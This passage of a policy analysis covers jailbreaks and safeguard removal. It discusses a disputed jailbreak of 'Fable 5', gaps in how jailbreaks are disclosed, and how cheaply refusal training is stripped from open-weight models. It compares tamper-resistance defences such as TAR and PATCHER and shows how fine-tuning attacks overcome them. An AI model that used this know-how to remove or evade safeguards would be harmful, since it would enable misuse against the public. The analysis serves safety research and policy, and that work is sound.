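$$10\,(0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)$$

where $V$ and $M$ are the shares of tested companies and models that the jailbreak affects, $R$ is the share of subjects it works on and $F$ is the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and gets answers of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. This is useful for deciding how many companies to warn. It is less useful for deciding how worried to be, since a jailbreak could score highly by extracting material that anyone can find in a library.

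### The Amazon finding on Fable 5

Amazon's report on Fable 5, which described several software flaws and one demonstration exploit, was an early test of this kind of scale. Anthropic argues that the finding shows no capability gain, because weaker models matched those results in its own tests. If that is right, scoring stops at the first axis, capability gain, and the finding is rated CJS-0. But the comparison depends on how much help the weaker models had, because confirming a flaw in a few preselected lines is much easier than finding it in a large program.

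A more ambitious attacker might also have used the technique to get more from Fable 5 than the researchers did. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5 and reached only routine defensive work. The most convincing evidence for this would be a series of attempts to use the technique on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve, with Fable 5 failing all of them.

The finding looks worse on the other axes. The bypass worked on more than one flaw, so its breadth was above zero. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the technique trivial, which would mean high scores for ease of weaponization and perhaps for discoverability. An official had reason to be alarmed by how easy the bypass was, though its output gave an engineer much less cause for alarm.

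The government at first treated the finding as serious and restricted both models three days after their release. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That doesn't contradict the Amazon report, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw. However, the endorsement is second-hand, from a company that needed its models back, and a published test would be stronger evidence.

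Techzine sided with Anthropic and called the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", and an outsider can't safely claim much more than that.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of this finding seems more likely right than wrong. Anthropic's scale supports that account less than it may appear to, because the company drafted the scale after the dispute and made capability gain, its own best argument, the first axis. The Forum later gave capability gain even more weight, which suggests that other companies find the principle reasonable, though they would also benefit from it if someone broke their models' safeguards.

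Anthropic says the new classifier lets the reported technique through in under 1% of cases, and that those answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Someone who kept trying would also trigger dozens of blocks for each success, which should make the account easy to spot. But the classifier's extra false alarms made the product worse for honest programmers, and if Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the repair protected very little. Anthropic may have accepted this to get Fable 5 back on the market.

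### Bypasses that hosts never hear about

Criminals don't submit their jailbreaks to bug bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. If a host receives no reports for a month, its model may be secure, or attackers may be keeping their jailbreaks secret.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish, and their method gives a rough idea of how many bypasses testers have missed. If one team finds $n_1$ bypasses, a second team independently finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

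$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 20 bypasses and another finds 15, with 5 in common, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 30 different bypasses between them, so an estimated 30 remain undiscovered. Teams that start from the same public techniques will find more of the same bypasses than independent teams would, which makes the estimate too low. The teams also have to compare their lists, which current rules often prevent.

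Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, it is unclear whether the researcher may warn the competitor.

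Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before the flaw is repaired would let anyone use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy without an end date. They would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Anthropic's channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks on Fable 5 comes close. Anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. However, it offers no payment and covers only one subject on one model.

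At other companies, a report may go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google instead relies on feedback buttons and forms inside its products, which have no place to describe a technique and don't guarantee a response. A researcher who gets no answer may publish the jailbreak to force a repair, or sell it.

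A company may even prefer not to reply. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a risk could help someone who sues the company for negligence. It is hard to know how often this affects decisions, since a company that ignored a report for legal reasons would be unlikely to admit it.

Developers also rate the severity of the reports they accept, often by rules outsiders can't see. Each has a reason to understate it, because a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Gleave says that even FAR.AI, with its many contacts, finds that developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts graded the companies' risk assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-.

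Their remedy is an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, grade them by one published standard, warn every affected company at once and set a deadline after which researchers could publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software security since 1988. It passes reports of flaws to the companies affected and publishes advisories once repairs are out. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into that centre's process, but it works only if developers choose to take part.

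The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long each took to fix. Outsiders could then use real repair times in place of the hypothetical three days. They would still have to guess how long attackers had been using each jailbreak before anyone reported it.

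## Restrictions on models whose weights are public

A host that learns of a jailbreak can repair its own model but not the copies on other people's computers, so the first bypass that works on a published model keeps working for as long as anyone has the file. The share of time that a restriction can be bypassed is $R/(U+R)$, where $U$ is the time it holds and $R$ is the time a repair takes. For copies the host can't repair, $R$ has no limit, so the share approaches 100%.

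The host's identity checks, bans and filters stop working once a model's weights are public, because people can get the weights and use them directly (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools valuable for people who want them, but anyone else can switch them off.

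Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month. If testers found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but people who preferred the faulty one could keep using it.

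### How cheaply people remove refusals

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested how hard it is to strip the refusals from open-weight models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the account reprinted in The Irish Times, says the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, with a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. Altered models then answered questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The tool's author told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

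He also said that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, though a few popular ones probably account for most of the downloads. These are his own figures, and downloads aren't the same as users. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, lists over 6,000 models altered by one method, up from about 600 in 2024. Alice's chief executive says the work once needed a senior data scientist at a leading lab and now needs a \$400 laptop.

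The test showed that the altered models would answer, but not that the answers were right or that an attacker couldn't have found them elsewhere. Many of the people who download these models probably just dislike having harmless requests refused, which is also a common complaint about hosted models. But the test does show that refusal training doesn't restrict a published model in the sense used so far, of taking more time or money to get around than attackers will spend, because removing it takes only ten minutes. Google didn't dispute this, and called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

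### Training a model to survive tampering

Developers usually check at release whether a model refuses harmful requests, while researchers working on tamper resistance try to make it keep refusing after someone has fine-tuned it to comply. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called TAR, which many later studies use as a reference point.

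The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeats a loop many times:

1. Take the current weights and fine-tune a copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard is left in the copy.
3. Adjust the original weights so that more of it would be left next time.
4. In the same adjustment, correct any loss of general ability.

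In symbols, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ means the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over several kinds of attack. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model still behaves safely. The second loss, $L_{\text{retain}}$, is low if the model the developer will publish still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activations stay close to what they were before. The two $\lambda$s set how much each loss counts. Without the second term, the developer could achieve a low loss by overwriting the weights with noise, which would prevent misuse but also make the model useless.

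The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues found that it worked better to reward the attacked model for being maximally uncertain about the dangerous answers, rather than confidently wrong. With that loss, the simulated attacker failed throughout. The more obvious choice, making the attacker's own training go as badly as possible, disrupted only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered.

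They tested the result against up to 26 attacks, many of which the training hadn't included, and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what the model cost to train, since that money could instead train a model without safeguards. That limit is fair, but an enormous range of budgets falls below it.

### What happened when other people attacked the defences

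*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, re-examined TAR and another defence called RepNoise. It warns that these defences are so hard to test that audiences can easily think them more durable than they are. According to the summary in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), changing the attacker's training software, learning schedule, prompt format or data overturned the original conclusions, and so did repeating the attack with different random seeds. An attacker who fails at first can therefore sometimes succeed by running the same attack again.

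According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes several examples. At eight per step, 500 steps cover 4,000 examples.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tests nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, most with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most damaging one, as a patient attacker would. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

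They also excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. When they dropped this condition, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's knowledge score from 59% to 18%, and a model that impaired may agree to any request without being able to help with it.

Even with the condition, at least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. Larger models were no safer, and in a preliminary test with 64 training examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may weaken its refusals without noticing.

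TAR did better than the other four defended models in the comparison, at a price:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Harmfulness after the worst attack | General knowledge score before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL, another defence | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

About 8 points of the drop in TAR's knowledge score came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. A developer would give up much of the model's usefulness for a modest reduction in harm.

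Hossain and colleagues did find that a defence called Booster worked when they limited the attacker to 64 steps and to data that was only 2% harmful. Tuned against that attack, Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it still failed against the full-strength attack. Someone who holds the weights has no reason to accept such limits, but a host that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own machines can impose them. These defences may therefore be more useful for hosted models than for the published ones they were designed for.

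### Attackers can train for longer

Zloczower and colleagues offer an explanation for these failures. The developer has to fix the defence before release, and the attacker chooses afterwards how long to train. They reviewed 15 defences and found that each protects against a limited picture of the attacker. One family, for example, minimises a loss that includes the term

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

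where $L_{\text{align}}$ is low if the model is both safe and useful, and $\delta$ is a change to the model from some set $\Delta$ of small changes. The model stays safe under the worst change in the set. Nothing keeps the attacker inside the set, and with enough steps they leave it. Other families scramble what the model has learned about harmful topics, simulate a short attack as TAR does, or try to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general ability.

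To test this, the researchers applied six defences to each of four models and attacked every combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. In all 72, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

The smallest of the 72 increases was only 0.022, so the count makes the result sound stronger than it is. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. After three passes through the attacker's data, it made practically no difference which defence the developer had chosen, or whether there was one.

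One combination of defence and model held, with the defence VAA keeping the harmfulness of the model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model started out much less capable than the ordinary one (0.425 against 0.664 on a set of general tests). On Qwen3-8B, VAA let harmfulness rise partway while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which would also hinder an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and stopped after three passes, so nobody knows whether VAA on Zephyr would hold for ten.

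If defences fail because the simulated attack is too short, the developer can simulate a longer one. The difficulty is cost, since TAR starts a fresh simulated attack for every adjustment it makes. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University, gets round this by reusing attacks. Its method, PATCHER, runs a 300-step attack once and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then spends 1,000 steps minimising

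$$L(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low if the model gives safe answers. With $\alpha$ at one half, the model has to be equally safe with and without the attack added to its weights. Then a new attack starts, and the cycle repeats 15 times.

After a 2,000-step attack, PATCHER's model gave fully harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for a model with plain safety training and 91.2% for the researchers' version of TAR. PATCHER took about 2.3 times as long as plain safety training, or about 1.6 times as long when its two stages ran in parallel on more chips.

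But in those results, the attacker used the same kind of data as the simulated attacks. When the attacker used a quite different dataset, PATCHER's figure rose to 71.4%, against 76.1% for plain safety training. Real attackers choose their own data, so the second comparison seems more relevant. The main tests also used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 is more than 600 times as large.

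Even a defence that worked as advertised would add very little to an attacker's costs. If each fine-tuning step takes one second on a chip that rents for \$3 an hour, 500 steps take about eight minutes and cost 42 cents, and 10,000 steps take less than three hours and cost about \$8. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think getting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, though nobody has shown how big. It is hardly an obstacle to removing refusals, because researchers have already published sets of harmful questions and answers.

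### Leaving dangerous material out

The need for training data hinders an attacker more if the model never learned the dangerous subject. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows but leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead describes filtering documents related to biological threats out of the text that a model first learns from. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject from scratch, and needs the documents to do it.

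Casper and colleagues, who include that study's lead author, report that models trained this way withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, compared with several hundred for safeguards added after training. The multi-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. It also removed many harmless documents, which may make the model less useful for ordinary biology.

The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats quite well when the researchers put a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer into the prompt. Filtering had removed what it remembered but not its ability to understand and explain a technical document. A hosted model could refuse such a request, or its host could notice the document in it. If the model is published, a user can disable the refusal, and there is no host to check the request.

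How much this matters depends on the attacker. Somebody who already has the right paper and only wants it explained loses nothing, but a beginner who doesn't know which paper to look for may lose a good deal. This is because human experts search their own field much better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models. They mention one unlearning technique that stopped a model from using dangerous material in the prompt, but fine-tuning reversed the effect, and nobody yet has a safeguard that resists both.

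Filtering doesn't always work, either. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. It seems to work best when the developer can remove most of a scientific field from the training data, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. Hacking is hard to filter because the same text is useful for attacking and defending programs. Developers may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, when correcting it could mean starting again.

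Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge could be too "naive" to detect when someone is using it for harm. That would be a serious drawback in a hosted model, which ought to detect such use. It matters less in a model whose weights are public, because anyone can stop it from acting on what it detects.

### The decision to publish

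A developer has the most control over an open-weight model just before releasing it. If someone can remove the model's refusals in ten minutes, the developer should test what it can do without them before deciding whether to release it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that leading open-weight developers did this rigorously. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes that test. Statements about Google's and Meta's practices don't include results that outsiders can check. Google told the Financial Times that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations. A person close to Meta said the company holds back any model that it judges a catastrophic risk and can't make safe enough.

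The developer can also publish in stages. It might offer the model through an API for a few months, watch what people try to do with it, and release the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. It could also let customers fine-tune the hosted version, to see how they would alter the published one. During this period it can still add filters or cancel the release. Releasing the weights to a small group first is riskier, because any member can pass the file on, as happened with LLaMA.

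Some researchers want technical compromises between releasing a model's weights and keeping them private. In split deployment, the user runs part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers, so the user can't run the full model independently. This is slow because the two parts have to communicate for every token, and attackers can fairly easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Computing on encrypted data would also keep the developer involved, but Casper and colleagues say it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than Kimi K2 has.

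### Download sites and clouds

Once a model's weights are public, only the companies that help people find and run the model can still control it. Hugging Face, for example, could remove the 6,000 altered models it lists. Many casual users wouldn't make their own, but anyone willing to spend ten minutes still could.

Casper and colleagues note that sites hosting models already struggle to identify those that violate their policies, because there are so many models and running attacks on each one is expensive. Many of the altered models on Hugging Face are labeled as altered in their names, but uploaders would stop labeling them if the site banned them. Researchers can partly reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights alone. This could show a site which well-known model an upload comes from, but not whether someone altered it to help with crime or with writing fiction.

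The sites also have to decide what to ban. GitHub, which hosts the tool from the Financial Times test, told the newspaper that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because security researchers learn from it. Under that policy, GitHub can keep hosting a tool that removes a model's refusals.

NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face gives it control of the main download site for open-weight models, and NVIDIA also makes such models and sells the chips to run them. A government that wants a model taken down can now take its request to a large American company with much other business to protect. But NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run their own models, so it has little commercial reason to remove popular ones on its own initiative. If it became strict about removing models, uploaders could move to a site in another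 country or to file-sharing.

Cloud companies have more ways to enforce restrictions, at least on large models, because few people own the eight chips that Kimi K2 needs. A company such as FriendliAI, which runs open-weight models for customers, can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, but a customer it refuses can rent bare chips elsewhere and load the same weights. A company that rents out bare chips usually can't see what its customers compute, and with confidential computing it can't see this at all. Small models run on laptops, so people can use them without a cloud company.

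So these companies can make misuse of a published model less convenient and catch some careless people. But none of them can change the model for everyone, the way the host of a closed model routinely does.

### How much time a restriction on a closed model buys

A restriction on a closed model stops mattering once attackers can get the same help from a published one. Let $L$ be the lag, meaning the time from the release of a closed model until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Let $D$ be any extra time that open-weight developers hold their models back, $A$ the time it takes to remove the refusals, and $B$ the time until attackers have a dependable bypass for the closed model itself. The restriction then keeps the capability from attackers for

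$$T = \min(B,\; L + D + A)$$

Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months. They base this partly on a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, which found that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, which fits Casper and colleagues' estimate, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is helping it close that gap.

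Suppose that the lag is nine months, nobody holds anything back, and removing the refusals takes a day. A perfect restriction on the closed model then delays access to the restricted capability by nine months and a day. If better tamper resistance made removal take a week, the total would rise by six days. If open-weight developers each spent three months on a staged release, it would rise by three months. But the first developer to publish determines this staging delay, $D$, so a single developer that released its weights immediately would bring $D$ back to zero.

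For a poorly defended model, $B$ is the smaller number. If testers can break a model for \$58, the lag behind it matters little. Testers have found no dependable jailbreak for Fable 5 in thousands of hours, so the lag behind that model probably matters more than the next jailbreak.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first partners in April 2026, so a lag of 6 to 12 months would put an open-weight model with similar hacking ability between October 2026 and April 2027. That is only a rough guide, because general benchmarks may be poor predictors of one dangerous skill. Kimi K2.7 had already matched Fable 5 by June on the minor flaws in the Amazon report, but Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 could still do things no other model could.

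Restrictions on closed models can remain useful after nine months because by then the developer has usually released a better model. At any moment, they limit access to roughly the abilities that closed models gained in the last 6 to 12 months, since older abilities are already available in models with public weights. Attackers limited to a laptop are further behind, because a model small enough to run on one is generally weaker than the best published models.

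The value of a nine-month delay depends on what defenders do with it. The members of Project Glasswing reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in roughly the first two months. At that pace they would find about 45,000 in nine months. The easy ones come first, and the flaws still have to be fixed once found, but defenders could fix many of them before attackers get a similar tool. Nine months helps much less in biology, because developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can take years. Fortunately, leaving material out of the training data seems to work best for biology, where a delay helps least, and less well for hacking.

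### The case for publishing weights

The evidence in this section is also a reason not to stop publishing weights altogether, because a good share of what outsiders know about how refusals work, and why they are so fragile, comes from models whose weights they could study. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of nine attacks on 21 models, about 7,500 attempts in all, and a company probably wouldn't allow that many deliberate attempts to break a model on its servers. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones.

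Ordinary users also benefit from open-weight models, which cost less and let a hospital keep its records on site. The June 2026 order cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but nobody could have cut off Kimi K2. If a government or a few companies abused their control over hosted models, published models would be the main alternative, and they can be one only because nobody can recall them.

Developers could instead give vetted researchers private access to the weights, which would provide some of the scientific benefit with less risk. This wouldn't help the hospital or protect anyone from an overbearing host, and the developer would choose who could scrutinize its work.

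The strongest argument for publishing a particular model is that it adds little to what people can already download. This is plainly true of most models. A new open-weight model that is slightly worse than last month's gives attackers nothing new, and restricting it would only annoy honest users. The argument is weaker for the most capable models. If every developer publishes a model just a little more capable than the best public one, each can truthfully say that it added almost nothing, but after a year of such steps anyone can download a model that does what only closed models could do at the start. To avoid this, a developer has to compare its model, with the refusals removed, against a fixed level of danger as well as against its competitors' latest release.

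## Enforcing terms of use, licences and contracts

A developer that publishes its weights usually attaches a licence to them, and a company that hosts a model makes its customers accept terms of use. When someone gets past the technical limits, the developer can try to enforce these terms in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that the developer would often lose. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use. Yet people were openly using image models such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, which the licences of such models almost always forbid.

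### What the documents say

Terms for hosted models and licences for downloaded ones forbid many of the same things. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google bar their customers from using their services to build competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned using the model's output to improve any other language model. Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1 and instead required anyone who builds on Llama to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Both terms and licences also ban harmful uses, such as promoting violence or impersonating people. Open and Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL) attach such bans to models that people can download. The one for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, forbids using the model to give medical advice.

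Some of these rules are not enforced by any technical limit. Henderson and other researchers found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though the terms restricted it.

A host can respond to a breach by closing the user's account, without going to court. OpenAI did this to a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. The developer of a downloaded model has no account to close, so it has to find the user and sue.

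### Whether there is anything to license

A copyright licence works because copying without permission is illegal. If the developer permits copying only on certain conditions, a person who breaks them loses the permission and infringes the copyright. A stranger who copies the file without seeing the licence also infringes, which makes copyright much more useful here than a contract. The condition has to concern the copying itself, because courts treat other promises in a licence as ordinary contract terms. But this assumes that copyright protects the file, and Henderson and Lemley think it probably doesn't protect model weights.

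US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office says a person must have exercised "creative control" over a work. It compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the machine decides how to carry out the prompt. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights, since engineers choose the data and the training method but nobody chooses the value of each weight. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a set of weights is arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

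Copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't readily read it. One could argue that it should also cover weights, since a weights file is likewise a long string of numbers that can be copied exactly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, whereas no person wrote the weights in any form. This is a good answer, but developers make many deliberate choices to get the behaviour they want, and a judge might give those choices more credit. The cost of training shouldn't matter, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort alone doesn't earn a copyright.

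Developers have no better claim to the model's outputs, and most of them assign whatever rights they have in the outputs to the user. They might have a copyright in the selection of the training data if the selection was creative, but taking everything available on the internet isn't creative. Copyright probably does cover the software that runs the model, but that helps developers very little because a user can run the same weights with other software.

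Henderson and Lemley also consider whether a developer could train its model to memorise text that the developer owns, and then claim that every copy of the weights contains a copy of that text. AI companies are unlikely to argue this in court, because authors make the same argument when they sue AI companies for training on their books.

### Suing for breach of contract

A contract can be enforced without copyright, but only if the user agreed to it. US courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept and refuse to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Many services, including ChatGPT, use something in between, a notice near the sign-in button that continuing means accepting the terms. Anthropic requires people to accept its terms to open a Claude account, and Meta requires them to accept the licence before they download Llama from its official page. So the large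 developers mostly have valid contracts with the people they deal with directly.

The next obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract claims arise under state law, and US appeals courts disagree about when copyright law overrides them. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), one court held that a contract isn't equivalent to copyright because it binds only the parties to it, and several other courts followed.

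In 2022 another appeals court decided the other way in a case about song lyrics. The website Genius, which publishes lyrics that its users transcribe, accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying the transcriptions. Genius didn't own the songs, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement, and the court held that its contract claim also tried to control copying. Two years later, Judge William Alsup threw out similar claims by X, the social media company, against Bright Data, a firm that collected public posts and sold the data. X doesn't own its users' posts either. Alsup objected that X was using terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to set up a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted.

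Henderson and Lemley think a ban on distillation looks almost exactly like the Genius case, because the developer doesn't own the answers but wants to control who copies them to make something new. The claim would also be awkward to bring, since many developers defend their own training on other people's writing as fair use. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating people or writing malware, have better prospects because they protect privacy or safety, which a court could reasonably treat as different from controlling copies. If Henderson and Lemley are right, the terms that matter most for safety are easier to enforce than the ones that protect the developer's business.

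A developer that wins may still recover little money in court. It has to prove its own losses, and when someone uses a chatbot to spread disinformation, most of the damage falls on other people. Developers may also prefer to avoid a test case. Losing would weaken every developer's terms, and winning would help the websites that want to sue AI companies for collecting their data. Henderson and Lemley suggest this is why Google hasn't sued the companies reported to be collecting YouTube videos against its terms.

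### When a stranger downloads an altered copy

Suppose a developer publishes a model under a licence that bans fraud and requires users to pass the licence on with any copy. Anna accepts the licence, removes the model's refusals, and uploads the altered version to another site without the licence. Ben finds the altered model there and uses it to write scam emails.

The developer has a contract claim against Anna, if it can find out who she is. A court could order her to delete her upload, but she can't delete anyone else's copy. Ben never agreed to anything, so the developer has no contract with him. Copyright would bind him if it protected the weights. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against the next owner of an object or a piece of software, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that there is any property here for a restriction to attach to.

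The developer can also send the download site a copyright notice asking it to remove the file. Meta did this after the LLaMA leak but stopped when people began to contest the notices. A cautious site may comply even if the notice has no good legal basis, so notices are an easy way to remove the most visible copies.

Suing individuals costs far more. If each lawsuit cost \$50,000, suing over each of the 3,500 altered models that people reportedly made with a single tool would cost \$175 million, and the downloads would remain. Henderson and Lemley reply that the big AI companies can afford lawyers, and a few well-chosen cases might indeed influence businesses. A company with a legal department will probably obey a licence that it thinks a court might enforce, but an individual like Ben won't read it.

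Some lawmakers have relied on licences anyway. California's AI Transparency Act makes providers of AI systems require their licensees to preserve hidden labels in generated content. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the labelling, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The threat of revocation gives the provider leverage over a company that signed a licence, but not over Ben, who doesn't have one.

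A prosecutor can still charge Ben with fraud, whatever the licence says. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, not a model developer, sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach because they want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are illegal instead of leaving it to companies' terms.

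### Other laws a developer can use

Several other laws don't depend on the user having agreed to anything.

| Law | What the developer has to show | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | It took reasonable care to keep the information secret, and the defendant got it by improper means | Stolen weights |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | The defendant entered a computer, or a part of one, without permission | Stolen passwords and keys |
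| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) | The defendant bypassed a technical lock on a copyrighted work, or supplied a tool for doing so | Break-ins to the host's own software |
| Trespass to chattels | The defendant harmed the computer system itself | Automated requests heavy enough to disrupt a service |

Trade secret law suits a theft like Linwei Ding's, but it allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. A distiller can argue that it only reverse engineered the model. Many terms of use forbid reverse engineering, but courts are split on whether those clauses are enforceable. Weights that the developer has published are no longer secret, and stolen weights become harder to call secret once thousands of strangers have them.

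Many courts used to let companies sue under the CFAA, the main US law against hacking, when someone used a website in a way that its terms prohibited. The Supreme Court ended this in Van Buren v. United States (2021), which held that people violate the CFAA by entering parts of a computer system that are closed to them, not by misusing access they legitimately have.

Some scholars argue that refusal training closes off part of a model, so a jailbreak could count as unauthorised access. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, since the user only types a question into the box provided. The argument is even weaker for a downloaded model, because the developer has already given the user the whole model.

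The DMCA claim has a similar weakness. A refusal limits what the model writes and doesn't control access to a copyrighted work. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's guardrails is not circumvention under section 1201. Researchers who test safeguards had asked for an exemption, and the Office concluded they didn't need one.

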